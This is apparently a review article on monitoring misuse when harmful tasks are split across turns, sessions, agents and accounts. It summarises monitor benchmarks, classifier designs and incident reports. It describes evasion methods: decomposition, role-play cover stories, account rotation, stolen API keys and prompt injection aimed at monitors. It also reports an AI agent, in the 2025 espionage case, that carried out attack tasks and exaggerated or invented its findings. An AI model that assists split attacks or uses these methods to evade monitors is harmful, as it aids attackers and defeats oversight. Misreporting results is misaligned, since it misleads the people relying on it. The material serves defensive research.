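The researchers tested 17 monitor configurations, of which 14 were ways of prompting a general model and three were set-ups of models trained as safety filters. The table shows results on split tasks for four of the prompted monitors, all using Gemma 4. Each of the last two columns uses the threshold that gives the best result for that column with a false-positive rate of at most 10%.

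| What the monitor judges | AUC | Recall | First flag inside the window |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's current message alone | 0.90 | 78% | 33% |
| The overall intention, from the whole conversation | 0.96 | 96% | 17% |
| The agent's current action, in light of the whole conversation | 0.95 | 94% | 43% |
| Suspicious quotations that a first model call has picked out | 0.95 | 93% | 50% |

The monitor that judged overall intention was the best at telling harmful conversations from harmless ones, but among the worst at timing its flags. With Alibaba's Qwen3.6 in place of Gemma, the best configuration's first flag fell inside the window 54% of the time.

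Even those figures are optimistic, because the researchers chose the thresholds on the same transcripts used for the results. When they instead fixed the thresholds beforehand on a separate set of harmless conversations, the figure for the monitor that judged quotations fell from 50% to 38%, and the figure for the one that judged overall intention fell from 17% to 4%. Recall hardly changed. A provider also has to set its threshold in advance, so the lower figures are more realistic.

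Unrelated requests weakened monitoring less here than Chen's finding might suggest. When each gap between harmful steps had a 50% chance of receiving a harmless request, the average harmful transcript grew from 30 messages to 42, and the Gemma monitors' recall fell by one to five percentage points.

Small monitors also performed well. A Qwen3.5 model with two billion parameters reached an AUC of 0.94 when it judged overall intention. Asking for long step-by-step reasoning was rarely worth the extra computation. With it, Qwen3.6 wrote 38 to 113 times as much text, and its AUC fell slightly. Gemma's AUC rose by 0.01 to 0.04, but it wrote 49 to 80 times as much text.

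Judging the agent's action also worked better in the prompt-injection tests. All of those transcripts contain the planted instruction, including the harmless ones in which the agent ignores it. The monitor that judged overall intention reacted to the instruction whether or not the agent followed it, and its AUC was 0.52, barely better than guessing. The monitor that judged the agent's current action had an AUC of 0.985.

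A single model, Gemma, wrote all the agents' replies, so these results may not carry over to real agents. Gemma also saw each task's overall goal while writing, and sometimes acted on it too early. To check whether this helped the monitor, the researchers had Gemma rewrite 50 harmful transcripts without seeing the goal. The monitor flagged 40 of the rewritten transcripts, compared with 42 of the originals, so the effect was probably small.

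In another test, a model reworded the agent's explanations to hide the harm, with up to five attempts per transcript. Neither monitor missed more than two of 40 split tasks. But the model could not change the agent's actions, whereas a real attacker could.

### Why first flags come early

Almost all the badly timed flags were early. With thresholds fixed beforehand, the monitor that judged overall intention raised its first flag before the window in 89% of harmful transcripts, inside it in 4% and after it in 1%, and never flagged the other 6%. The monitor that judged quotations flagged 52% of harmful transcripts too early and 2% too late.

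Part of the explanation is how the benchmark defines harm. It places preparation, such as writing a deceptive message but not yet sending it, before the window. Of the 21 early flags the researchers examined, 18 were on such preparation. Two were on steps that were already harmful, so the window should have started sooner, and one had no connection to harm.

The monitor that judged overall intention also lost credit for flags that came one message too early. It scored every message, including the user's, and often flagged a harmful request before the agent agreed to it, but the window can only open with a message from the agent. When the researchers counted only its scores on the agent's messages, its share of well-timed flags rose from 17% to 41%. Starting the window four messages earlier raised the results of five monitors by 14 to 27 points.

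Whether an early flag is a failure depends on what the provider does with it. A human reviewer may welcome the extra time, but a flag that automatically ends the conversation will also cut off people who take the same first steps for a good reason. The 10% limit on false positives only partly reflects this problem, because the harmless transcripts are ordinary multi-step tasks, few of which are likely to begin the way the harmful ones do.

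### Requests that the agent refuses

The 1,644 refusal transcripts are a harder test, because each copies the opening of a harmful transcript word for word. The researchers made three versions of each source transcript. In one, the agent refuses at the point where it would first have done something harmful. It therefore causes no harm, and the benchmark counts a flag on that version as a false positive.

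The monitors that judged the agent's actions still flagged 28% to 48% of these transcripts with most models, even though their thresholds kept false positives below 10% on ordinary conversations. They flagged the preparation the agent had carried out before refusing, and almost never the refusal itself.

Nine of the ten models tested flagged 82% to 99% of cases when used as monitors to judge overall intention. Most of them also gave the refusal message a suspicion score above 8 out of 10. A refusal usually gives the agent's reason, for example that the requests look like fraud, and a monitor looking for signs of a harmful goal treats that reason as confirmation.

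Flagging a request that the agent has already refused prevents nothing, and reviewing the flag takes time that the provider may need for conversations in which the agent complied. The flag may still be worth keeping, because the user did ask for something harmful and may try again with different wording. A provider could record refused requests separately instead of sending them to the same queue.

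### Blocking the answer that completes the task

A monitor that reads only the user's messages also misses how much the user has learned from the model's answers. If a treasure-hunt player asks for a tip, the answer "Row two" gives away half the location, while "Start early" reveals nothing about it. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, built TurnGate, a monitor that reads the conversation and the model's proposed answer, then blocks the answer or lets it reach the user.

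TurnGate looks for the answer that would complete a harmful capability. For a harmful goal *g*, that is the answer at turn

*t*\* = the first *t* for which Suff(*x*ₜ, *g*) = 1,

where *x*ₜ is the conversation so far plus the proposed answer, and Suff equals 1 if a capable person could now achieve the goal. For a cheat who already has the row, *t*\* is the turn at which the app is about to reveal the column. Blocking sooner interrupts a conversation that might be innocent, and blocking later is useless. The monitor doesn't know *g* when it is in use and has to infer the danger from the conversation.

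Shen and colleagues trained TurnGate on dialogues about chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker produced 8,000 harmful dialogues from 400 starting goals, and the researchers paired them with 8,000 harmless ones that used similar technical vocabulary. They first trained a small model, Qwen3-4B, on the correct decision at each turn. They then used reinforcement learning to reward it for blocking at the right turn and penalise it for early blocks, misses and false alarms. The table compares TurnGate with three other monitors on dialogues from goals outside the training data.

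| Monitor | Harmless dialogues left alone | Blocked at the right turn | Blocked early | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, reading only user messages | 65% | 29% | 30% | 41% |
| GPT-5.2, also reading the answers | 83% | 14% | 7% | 79% |
| Qwen3-4B, trained with one label per dialogue | 61% | 28% | 63% | 9% |
| TurnGate | 83% | 41% | 41% | 18% |

The first row shows a sequential monitor of the kind Chen and colleagues proposed, running on a newer model. It did much worse here than similar monitors on the Oxford benchmark. Two likely reasons are that the harmless dialogues here were designed to resemble the harmful ones, and that the attacker adapted its questions to the answers it received.

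GPT-5.2 missed most of the attacks even when it could read the answers, so much of TurnGate's advantage probably comes from its training, and the labels for individual turns seem especially important. The Qwen model trained on one label per dialogue caught more attacks than TurnGate, but usually too early, and it interrupted 39% of harmless dialogues. When a whole dialogue is labeled harmful, the monitor learns to treat its innocent opening as harmful too.

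Reinforcement learning reduced TurnGate's misses from 38% to 18%. About a third of that improvement came from blocking more attacks at the right turn, and the rest from blocking more of them early. TurnGate therefore prevents many more attacks than the other monitors with similar false-positive rates, but it is only moderately better at finding the decisive answer.

It also works less well on subjects it wasn't trained on. It missed 50% of cybersecurity attacks when trained only on chemistry, compared with 21% when trained on cybersecurity.

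Attackers also succeed more often when they keep trying. In live tests, the automated attacker tried a different approach whenever TurnGate blocked it. It succeeded on 26% of goals with one round of attempts and on almost 68% with five. Against Intention Analysis, an earlier method that infers the user's purpose without reading the latest answer, it succeeded on about 77% after five rounds.

The same reasoning applies to pictures. *Innocent Panels, Hateful Stories* (2026) studied hateful picture stories that users build up over several requests, each harmless alone. It recommends that an image service keep the user's requests in order and judge their combined meaning before generating each new picture. A monitor that worked this way achieved high recall with very few false positives. A social media platform that receives only the finished story can't intervene while it is being made.

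### Constitutional Classifiers++

Anthropic has used real traffic to its models to test a monitor that reads answers in context. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that blocks help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. The previous version used one filter for the user's input and another for the model's output. Attackers got past it by scattering pieces of a request through a longer text for the model to reassemble, or by having the model answer in code words that meant nothing without the question.

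The new version replaces both filters with an *exchange classifier*, which checks the model's answer against the preceding conversation while the model is still writing. People whom Anthropic invited to attack this design found two serious weaknesses in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the older one. That is about half the rate, although two cases are too few for a precise comparison. The exchange classifier alone needed 50% more computing than the old pair of filters.

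To reduce the computing needed, Cunningham and colleagues added a *probe*, a simple formula applied to the model's internal activity as it writes. The probe needs almost no extra computing because the model has already produced that activity. It checks every exchange and sends about 5.5% to a larger classifier, and the system then combines the two scores. The full system needs about 3.5% as much computing as the old filters.

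The researchers trained the probe to avoid flagging conversations too early. Suppose two conversations open identically and only one turns harmful. Ordinary training would push the probe to rate the shared opening as 50% likely to be harmful, although nothing harmful has happened yet. The researchers instead weighted each position by *e*^*z*, where *z* is the probe's current score for that position. A position with a score of −3 then counts about 400 times less than one with a score of +3. Training therefore penalizes the probe only slightly for rating the opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident alarm in a harmless conversation.

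In a month-long trial on traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 from December 2025, the system flagged 0.05% of requests. Some of those may have been real misuse, so the false-positive rate was probably no higher than 0.05%. The system looks for a narrow range of dangerous subjects, which makes such a low rate easier to achieve than it would be for misuse in general. In about 1,700 hours of attacks, testers found one serious weakness, but no single method that got detailed answers to all eight forbidden test questions.

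These results are strong, but they can't be compared directly with TurnGate's. The testers could use any trick to get forbidden answers, and the headline figures don't show how well the system handles a conversation in which each answer is acceptable on its own.

Long agent runs make false alarms harder to control because the monitor checks each run many times. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) tested probes on 6,282 agent transcripts, averaging about 19 checks each. The researchers set their thresholds by the share of whole transcripts that the monitor wrongly flags, since one false alarm is enough to interrupt someone's work.

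## Tasks split across one user's sessions

On 1 January 2025, a US soldier blew up a rented Tesla Cybertruck outside the Trump hotel in Las Vegas. He died, and seven bystanders suffered minor injuries. Police found that he had used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to help plan the attack. Some of his questions were unremarkable by themselves. For example, he asked whether fireworks were legal in Arizona, according to Fortune's *Man who exploded Tesla Cybertruck outside Trump hotel used ChatGPT to plan* (2025).

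The case is only a partial example of decomposition. He also asked directly about explosives, according to ABC News' *Las Vegas Cybertruck explosion suspect used ChatGPT to plan attack* (2025). OpenAI told ABC News that ChatGPT had given information already public on the internet and had warned him against illegal activities. The Las Vegas Review-Journal's *Police* (2025) reported that he asked the questions on 27 December and that the local sheriff doubted they could have raised any flags. TechSpot adds that he asked them over an hour, so he may have used a single conversation. A monitor that reread that conversation could have judged the questions together, but not if he had opened a new session for each one.

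### What a new session hides

A new session clears the model's context, but the user still has the earlier answers. If a treasure-hunt player asks for the row in one session and the column in the next, a monitor that rereads only the current session has no reason to flag either question.

In *Magnet*, Isak and Dressman (2026) measured how much splitting a task across sessions helps an attacker. They took two harmful tasks that an expert had already split into steps, and gave the steps to nine models all in one prompt, one at a time in the same conversation, or each in its own session. They scored the combined results against a checklist, with a pass mark of 50%. Over 1,080 runs, the average success rate was 18.7% for one prompt, 26% for one conversation and 37.4% for separate sessions. The steps were the same each time, so the success rate probably rose because the model could read less of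 the task at once.

Refusals also made up a smaller share of the failures when the steps were in separate sessions. Splitting made little difference for two models, Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.4. With two tasks and 20 runs for each combination of model, task and delivery method, the experiment is too small to rank individual models.

*Hidden in Plain Sight* reports a larger effect for agents. The researchers gave seven agents the 253 tasks in their test set, DecompBench, both whole and split into steps. They cleared the conversation after every step, so only changes to files, databases and other systems carried over. Six of the seven agents refused 88% to 96% of the whole tasks. When the tasks were split, those six refused at least one step in only 6% to 17% of them. The share of tasks they fully completed rose from at most 2.8% to between 43% and 68%. The seventh agent, a smaller open model,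 refused few tasks even when they were whole.

When agents failed at a split task, it was usually because they made a mistake rather than because they refused. GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5 completed fewer split tasks than the smaller GPT-5 mini and Claude Haiku 4.5, which the researchers attribute to overthinking rather than greater caution. More reliable agents would probably complete more of these tasks unless their safeguards also improved.

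DecompBench does not test any detector, but in its design all the steps change the same databases and files, so a company that owns those systems could inspect the combined result even if the model provider has only separate transcripts. This would not work for the tasks Isak and Dressman studied, where only the attacker has all the pieces.

### Misuse uplift

Splitting a task is pointless if a free model without safeguards can already do all of it. *Misuse uplift* is how much more of a harmful task an attacker completes with a strong, guarded model than with a weak, unguarded one:

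Δ(*T*) = *r*(attack) − *r*(weak).

Here *T* is a set of harmful tasks, *r*(attack) is the share the attacker completes with the strong model's help, and *r*(weak) is the share the weak model completes when asked directly.

Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues (2025) built a test for this in *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* and revised it in April 2026. They found older tests unsuitable. Some were too easy, and most models scored above 80% on the relevant parts of one popular set after a simple jailbreak. Others contained almost nothing that a guarded model would refuse, and two Claude models with strong safety training answered more than 99.9% of the questions in one widely used set.

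Their method, Benchmarks for Stateful Defenses, generates multiple-choice questions and applies three filters. GPT-4.1 wrote 4,800 candidate biology questions. The researchers kept the 4,042 on which three strong models willing to answer them agreed. Of those, they kept the 1,227 that a safety-trained Claude model refused to answer, and then the 50 that weak models got wrong in at least four of five attempts. An appendix gives a figure of 7,500 candidates over three rounds, also ending with 50. The answers marked correct are those the strong models agreed on, and all three could be wrong.

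In the attack, a weak model, Qwen2.5-7B, splits each question into smaller ones, sends those to the strong model and works out a final answer from the replies. The table compares this attack with asking the strong model directly and with the most successful of four jailbreaks. Each attack could make up to twelve calls to the strong model per question.

| Strong model | Asked directly | Best jailbreak | Split |
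|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 1% | 19% | 51% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 3% | 47% | 46% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 15% | 67% | 66% |
| o3 | 31% | 57% | 69% |
| GPT-4o | 42% | 71% | 74% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 65% | 89% | 82% |
| o3-mini | 78% | 86% | 81% |

The contrast is greatest for GPT-5, whose score rose from 1.3% to 50.6%. Splitting clearly beat every jailbreak for GPT-5 and o3, but jailbreaks did about as well or better for most of the other models. Splitting helped only on questions the strong model would otherwise refuse, and it lowered the score on questions that models answered freely.

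The uplift is smaller than the jump from 1.3% to 50.6% suggests. GPT-5's direct score is so low because refusals count as wrong answers. Guessing among four options gives 25%, and the weak model does little better, so the formula gives an uplift of roughly 25 points. When the weak model answered the smaller questions itself, it scored about 28% to 33%. On that comparison, GPT-5's answers added around 20 points.

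GPT-5 also refused or failed to answer about half of the smaller questions. Many of these were evidently not harmless enough to pass, so the results probably understate what a more skilful attacker could do. The uplift was lower in a smaller set of 15 cybersecurity questions, partly because models refused fewer of the original questions.

The uplift also depends on the attacker's own model. Brown and colleagues repeated the test with much larger open models, whose weights anyone can download. Qwen2.5-72B scored 68% alone, and splitting the questions with GPT-5's help added only 10 points. Qwen3-235B gained nothing. Llama 3.1 405B gained 37 points, but its unaided score was low partly because it refused some questions. If open models keep improving, monitoring a guarded model will prevent less of this kind of misuse, because attackers won't need the guarded model's help.

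### Keeping a user's most suspicious prompts

Brown and colleagues first tested whether a filter could recognise the steps one at a time. They compared steps from the 50 refused questions with steps from an older set of questions that models answer freely. Llama Guard 3, a standard prompt filter, had an AUC of 0.60 on the steps, not far above guessing, and 0.71 on jailbreaks. After the researchers trained it on a fifth of the prompts, its AUC rose to 0.76 on the steps and 0.89 on jailbreaks.

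They then tried to identify harmful users instead of harmful prompts. The trained filter scores every prompt a user sends, in any session, and a buffer keeps the 30 highest-scoring ones. With each new prompt, a second model reads the buffer, and the service refuses further requests if that model judges that the user is assembling something harmful.

The benefit depended heavily on which model read the buffer. The AUC rose only from 0.76 to 0.79 with the trained Llama Guard, but from 0.71 to 0.86 with Llama 3 70B, a larger general model. Collecting the evidence in one place therefore helps much more if the model can infer how the pieces relate.

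Harmless filler weakens both this buffer and simpler designs. Suppose a treasure-hunt app keeps each player's last 30 questions. A player asks for a locker's row, chats about the weather for 30 messages and then asks for its column. By then the first question has dropped out of the record. A buffer that keeps the most suspicious prompts is more robust, because messages about the weather should not displace a question about the lockers.

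But the ranking makes mistakes, and it makes more of them as a user adds filler. At an AUC of 0.76, a random harmless prompt outranks a random harmful one 24% of the time. If a user has sent 400 prompts, four of them harmful, an average of about 95 harmless prompts will outrank any given harmful one, and the buffer holds only 30. Some harmful prompts will score well above average and stay in. Casual conversation would also rank lower than the technical questions in this test. Still, when one prompt in 100 was harmful and the threshold was low enough for 90% recall, only 13% of the buffer's flags were correct. The figure for the prompt-by-prompt filter was 1.5%, although it counts flagged prompts and the buffer's figure counts flagged users.

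A monitor that reads a user's entire history can still miss attacks split across sessions. *Cross-Session Threats in AI Agents* (Azarafrooz, 2026) compared a monitor that judged each session separately with one that read every message in order. Both lost about half their recall when the test changed from attacks diluted with other traffic to attacks rewritten to show up only across sessions. The full history fitted easily into the model's context window, but the model often failed to connect the evidence in it. The same model kept its recall on both sets when it instead read a buffer of the 50 highest-ranked messages.

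Reading a full history can also expose the monitor to prompt injection, because harmless messages from different sessions can combine into an instruction to the monitor that no single session contains. A buffer also takes less computation to read than a full history, especially if its contents change little between checks, because the provider can then reuse earlier work.

Azarafrooz, of Intrinsec AI, presents these results as a first look. Each of the two sets had 54 synthetic scenarios, and all the monitors used Claude models with first-draft instructions. The results support using a well-chosen summary over a raw log, but they don't show how large the advantage would be on a real service.

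### An inventory of capabilities

Isak and Dressman's detector, Magnet, records what a user has obtained, not how suspicious each request looked. Experts first list the components that each kind of attack requires. After every session, a language model reads only the AI's outputs and marks which components they contain. This prevents a false excuse in the user's messages, such as a claim to be a student, from affecting the result.

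For a treasure hunt, the list might have three components: the row, the column and the code that opens the locker. A player's record could develop like this:

| | Row | Column | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| First session | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Second session | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Third session | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Inventory | 1 | 1 | 0 |

The inventory has a 1 wherever any session has a 1. Asking for the row again doesn't change it, and neither does an unrelated session, such as one about the weather. The operator chooses how complete a set must be before Magnet flags the user. If the threshold is two of three components, Magnet flags this player after the third session, and a reviewer can see why.

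Isak and Dressman compared Magnet with two other detectors on 336 scenarios, with the harmless ones drawn from real ChatGPT conversations and failed attack attempts. One detector judged each session separately. The other, which they call a compression detector, selected the 20 messages most similar to the listed components and judged those together, much like the buffers above.

They summarised the results with F1, which is calculated as

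F1 = 2 · precision · recall / (precision + recall).

F1 is high only if precision and recall are both high. The per-session detector had 96.2% precision but only 44.6% recall, so its F1 was 61%, lower than the ordinary average of about 70%.

| Detector | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Per session | 96% | 45% | 61% |
| Compression | 95% | 72% | 82% |
| Magnet | 95% | 75% | 84% |

Most of the improvement comes from combining evidence across sessions, which both of the better detectors do. Magnet's recall is only three percentage points higher than the compression detector's. If half of the 336 scenarios were attacks, Magnet caught about five more of them.

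Magnet's advantage was larger when the attacker repeated material. With 25 copies of one session's messages, Magnet's recall fell from 73% to 66%, while the compression detector's fell from 59% to 43% because duplicates filled its 20 places. This is rough evidence, since the compression detector's recall had risen to 71% with 15 copies. In a separate test, harmless filler made little difference to either detector.

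A permanent inventory may flag heavy users who have done nothing wrong. Suppose an attack has three components, and each has a 1% chance of being recorded in any harmless session, either by mistake or because it has an ordinary use. After 100 sessions, a user has a 63% chance of having any given component on record and, if the components are independent, about a 25% chance of having all three. A web developer might complete the inventory for online fraud through normal work. The provider could let entries expire after some months, but a patient attacker could then wait between steps. Magnet's precision of 95% would also be much lower on a service where misuse is rare.

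### Links between sessions

A monitor can look for connections between sessions instead of keeping a list for each user. *FragBench* (Mehta, Selvanayagam and colleagues, 2026) tested this on reconstructions of 24 real cyber campaigns from public reports. In 13 of them, investigators had directly observed the attackers using language models. The researchers split each campaign into steps, made 100 variations and ran them in an isolated test environment. The set includes only attacks that had already passed a filter that judges one prompt at a time, so by design that filter does little better than guessing on it.

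The detector builds a graph in which each point is one use of a tool, such as opening a file. It connects successive actions in a session, as well as actions that mention the same file, web address or server, even in different sessions. If one session creates a guest list for a party and another emails that file to a printer, the detector connects the two actions. A trained model then scores the actions, taking connected actions into account.

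Of the seven detectors, the four that processed the graph directly had overall F1 scores of 0.94 to 0.96. The other three received only a summary of each action and its immediate neighbours, and scored 0.88 to 0.91. The summaries therefore keep most of the information useful for detection.

The results for single campaigns look much worse. The best detector's F1 ranged from 0.06 to 0.81, although its accuracy was about 95% for every campaign. Most of that variation is probably due to campaign size. Mehta and colleagues compared each campaign's few harmful actions with all the harmless actions in the test, and the detector wrongly flagged about 5% of the harmless ones. In a small campaign, these false flags far outnumbered the correct ones.

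A detector with 95% recall and a 5% false-positive rate has an F1 of 0.95 on 1,000 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions. On 20 harmful and 1,000 harmless actions, the same detector correctly flags 19 harmful actions and wrongly flags 50 harmless ones, so its F1 falls to 0.43. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* leaves F1 out of its results because F1 changes with the proportion of harmful actions. The FragBench and Magnet scores therefore can't be compared with each other, and neither can be used to predict a detector's F1 on live traffic.

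The FragBench data may also make detection too easy. Claude Sonnet 4.5 generated the harmless sessions, and a first version was almost trivial to tell apart from the attacks because each harmless task took only one session. Mehta and colleagues corrected that and several other differences, but acknowledge that some may remain. They also added files to pass information between the steps of an attack, which creates links in the graph. A real user could carry the same information in a notebook, which would not create those links.

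### What each detector assumes

Each of the three main detectors depends on some knowledge of the attacks and some way to connect the sessions.

| Detector | Knowledge of attacks | What connects the sessions | Test material |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brown and colleagues' buffer | Training examples from the same attack method | Stable user ID | Generated questions and simulated users |
| Magnet | Expert list of components | Stable user ID | Two staged attack types and real conversations |
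| FragBench | Training examples from the same campaigns | Shared files and addresses, similar commands | Reconstructed campaigns and generated harmless sessions |

None of these tests measures how well a detector catches an unfamiliar kind of attack. Isak and Dressman compare their method to antivirus-style signatures, which are precise for known threats and miss new ones. FragBench trains its detectors on variations of the same 24 campaigns it tests them on. A harder test would train them on 20 campaigns and measure recall on the other four. The buffer needs no list of components, so it may adapt better to new attacks, but Brown and colleagues trained its filter on steps produced by the same method as the test steps.

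It is reasonable to assume a stable user ID for a business customer with a contract, but less so for a free service, where someone can get a clean record by changing accounts. FragBench's links between files and addresses depend less on the ID, but they disappear if the sessions share nothing visible. Isak and Dressman also left out assistants that remember earlier sessions. Memory would give a monitor another place to look for accumulated material, but it would also make it easier for the user to continue a harmful task.

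The harmless examples in the tests matter as much as the attacks. Magnet's real conversations are the most natural of the three harmless sets, but ordinary chats rarely resemble the work of a security consultant or a toxicology student. Azarafrooz's test reports false alarms separately for easy harmless cases and for ones that resemble attacks. A provider would need the second figure, measured on its own customers, to estimate how many legitimate users a detector would interrupt.

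The detectors also differ in what a provider must store. A buffer holds the 30 prompts that a user might least want anyone to read. Magnet's inventory can be a row of ones and zeros, which reveals less and takes up almost no space. But if experts later add a component to the list, the provider can't check old sessions for it without saved transcripts.

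## Tasks split across agents, models and accounts

A buffer or inventory that follows a user between sessions works only if the provider can recognise the user. Someone can evade this tracking by splitting a task across several agents, models or accounts. A *coordinator*, which may be a person, a program or an AI model, keeps the goal and plan, gives each worker only its own narrow assignment, and combines the results. In the treasure hunt, one worker might ask for the row and another for the column, so that neither transcript contains the full location of the locker.

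The provider's evidence depends on how the coordinator splits the work. If several agents run under one account, the provider has every transcript and can connect them by user ID. If the coordinator uses models from several companies, each company has only part of the record. If the coordinator uses several accounts on one service, the provider has all the pieces but doesn't know they belong together. The coordinator can also combine these arrangements.

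### A capable model and a permissive one

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, studied attackers who split a task and give each part to the model best suited to it. A strong, guarded model might get the difficult but harmless parts, while a weaker model with poor safeguards gets the easy but malicious ones. The researchers used such combinations to produce insecure code, explicit images, hacking scripts and manipulative tweets, and succeeded much more often than with either model alone.

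Suppose a school gives its pupils an AI tutor that speaks excellent French but refuses to write homework essays. A pupil also has a cheap chatbot that writes anything but makes many mistakes in French. The pupil gets an English essay from the chatbot and asks the tutor to translate it one paragraph at a time. If the school tested each tool alone, it would correctly find that the tutor refuses to write essays and that the chatbot's French is too poor to fool a teacher. Pupils could still use the two together to hand in fluent essays they hadn't written.

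Jones and colleagues conclude that even a perfectly aligned model can enable misuse without producing a malicious output. They recommend extending *red-teaming*, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses, to combinations of models. Testing every combination is impractical, because 20 models already make 190 pairs. A developer could instead pair a new model with the best unguarded model available and measure misuse uplift, as Brown and colleagues did with GPT-5 and a small open model. The result would go out of date whenever someone released a better unguarded model.

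Such a test would reveal the problem without solving it. The school could stop the tutor from translating, but that would also take a useful tool away from pupils who write their own essays.

### The 2025 espionage campaign

In mid-September 2025, Anthropic detected hackers using Claude Code, its coding agent, to break into computer networks. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (November 2025) attributes the campaign to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations, including technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful break-ins.

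The group's software used Claude to divide each attack into technical tasks for other instances of Claude. Each task "appeared legitimate when evaluated in isolation". The software tracked progress and combined results from many sessions.

The operators also lied to Claude, claiming that they worked for legitimate cybersecurity firms and were testing defences. Anthropic describes this role-play as the key to getting Claude to take part, so the campaign combined task splitting with deception. Real security testers make similar requests, which made the cover story plausible.

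Anthropic estimates that AI carried out 80% to 90% of the tactical work. It based this estimate on the pace and volume of requests but did not explain how it calculated the figure, so the percentage is best treated as approximate. People chose the targets and approved the main escalations, such as moving from scouting a network to breaking into it. In one typical sequence, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. Claude exaggerated its findings and sometimes invented them, for example by reporting passwords that did not work, so the operators had to check its results.

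At its peak, the group sent thousands of requests, several per second, and the sustained activity eventually triggered detection. Over the next ten days, Anthropic's investigators mapped the operation and banned accounts as they identified them. *Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks* reports that they did this by piecing together evidence from separate agent sessions. A slower campaign might have gone unnoticed for longer.

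Some security researchers criticised Anthropic for publishing no indicators of compromise, such as server addresses or malware fingerprints, which other defenders could have used to look for the intruders and check the company's claims. Others doubted that AI had been as important as Anthropic said. Yann LeCun, then at Meta, accused the company of frightening people to get open models regulated out of existence.

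The complaint about missing evidence is fair, and it applies to both Anthropic's description of the splitting and its estimate of AI's share of the work. Anthropic's account also supports some of the doubts about AI's importance, since the group mostly used standard open-source tools and succeeded against only a few targets. Anthropic's next major report, in September 2026, did include indicators for many of its cases.

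### Later incidents

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers activity the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. It describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that targeted about fifty organisations. A lead agent divided the work among many subagents running in parallel. Each new session used saved notes to continue where an earlier one stopped. Publicly available software now provides much of this coordination, so attackers no longer have to build it themselves.

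In another case, a French-speaking activist targeted European political parties, media and think tanks, using stolen *API keys*, the credentials that let software use a model. The activist's software rotated between keys, so its requests mixed with those of the keys' legitimate owners. The activist gained internal access to at least 14 of the 42 targets. Stolen keys can be harder for a monitor to deal with than newly created accounts, because they come with a real customer's history and blocking one also cuts off that customer.

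People can use many accounts without splitting a task between them. Anthropic also found a propagandist in Bangladesh who rotated through 29 accounts to avoid usage limits and detection. Each account apparently served to mass-produce the same kind of fake news, so a monitor might have recognised the misuse from any one of them. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes attackers who automatically register and switch accounts, partly to exploit free trials. Companies that copy a rival's model may also spread their requests across fake accounts.

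A case reported by OpenAI is closer to strict decomposition. A Russian-speaking operator with several ChatGPT accounts asked for malicious code, and the model refused. The operator then asked for building blocks and, according to OpenAI, probably assembled them elsewhere.

Attackers also use more than one company's models. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2025) reports that the company was increasingly finding people who appeared to do this. One influence operation, probably from Russia, used ChatGPT to write prompts that seemed intended for other companies' video models.

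OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) shows that a refusal may achieve little when the user has alternatives. In October 2025, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign to discredit the Japanese politician Sanae Takaichi, who soon became prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but about two weeks later the user asked it to polish a status report on what was clearly the same campaign, which had apparently gone ahead without it. The user claimed that colleagues had experimented with Chinese open models, but OpenAI could not confirm this. The campaign seems to have had little effect, and most of the posts OpenAI found received no engagement.

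### How common is splitting?

Company reports show that attackers split tasks, but not how often. Anthropic says the cases in its September 2026 report "aren't typical misuse", because it chose the most notable and novel ones. Each company also sees only how its own models are used.

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) used a larger sample of 832 accounts that Anthropic banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. The sample includes only accounts with enough detail to classify, so it isn't representative either. The share they rated as medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of the year to 56% in the second, though they acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the increase.

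Guru and colleagues classified the activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of hacking techniques, which has no entry for an AI agent that coordinates a whole attack. The 2025 espionage group received the highest possible risk score, but it used 30 techniques, about as many as dozens of medium-risk users each did. The researchers also treat each account as a separate actor, so a person who split one task across ten accounts could count as ten people with smaller tasks.

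Splitting could look rarer than it is if companies detect split tasks less often than whole ones. Suppose a company's service receives 1,000 harmful tasks in one piece and 1,000 split tasks. If the company detects 90% of the whole tasks and 20% of the split ones, it records 900 and 200. Splitting then appears to account for 18% of misuse, when it actually accounts for half. If the company got better at detecting split tasks, its next report would show an increase in splitting even if attackers had changed nothing.

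### A weak coordinator with strong workers

*Stateful Online Monitoring Catches Distributed Agent Attacks*, co-written by the lead author of the earlier work on misuse uplift, tested how well a weak model can coordinate stronger ones. The coordinator, an open model called gpt-oss-120b, had the whole goal and gave narrow assignments to agents running GPT-5.2. It described the assignments as ordinary engineering work, and each agent started with a fresh context. The test used ten hard exercises from Cybench, a collection of cybersecurity puzzles.

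Alone, gpt-oss-120b solved none of the exercises. With up to ten GPT-5.2 workers, it solved 36.7% when it disguised the assignments and 40% when it didn't, so the disguise made little difference. With up to 20 workers, the success rate fell to 20%. The researchers also tried GLM-5, a stronger open model, as coordinator. It solved 90% of the exercises both alone and with disguised assignments, so the guarded workers provided no measurable uplift.

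Splitting a task can improve performance as well as hide the goal. In a separate test with 12 exercises, the coordinator sent each step to GPT-5.2 in one continuous conversation. The coordinator solved 64% of the exercises when it adapted each step to the previous answer, but 28% when it followed a fixed plan. GPT-5.2 alone solved 44%.

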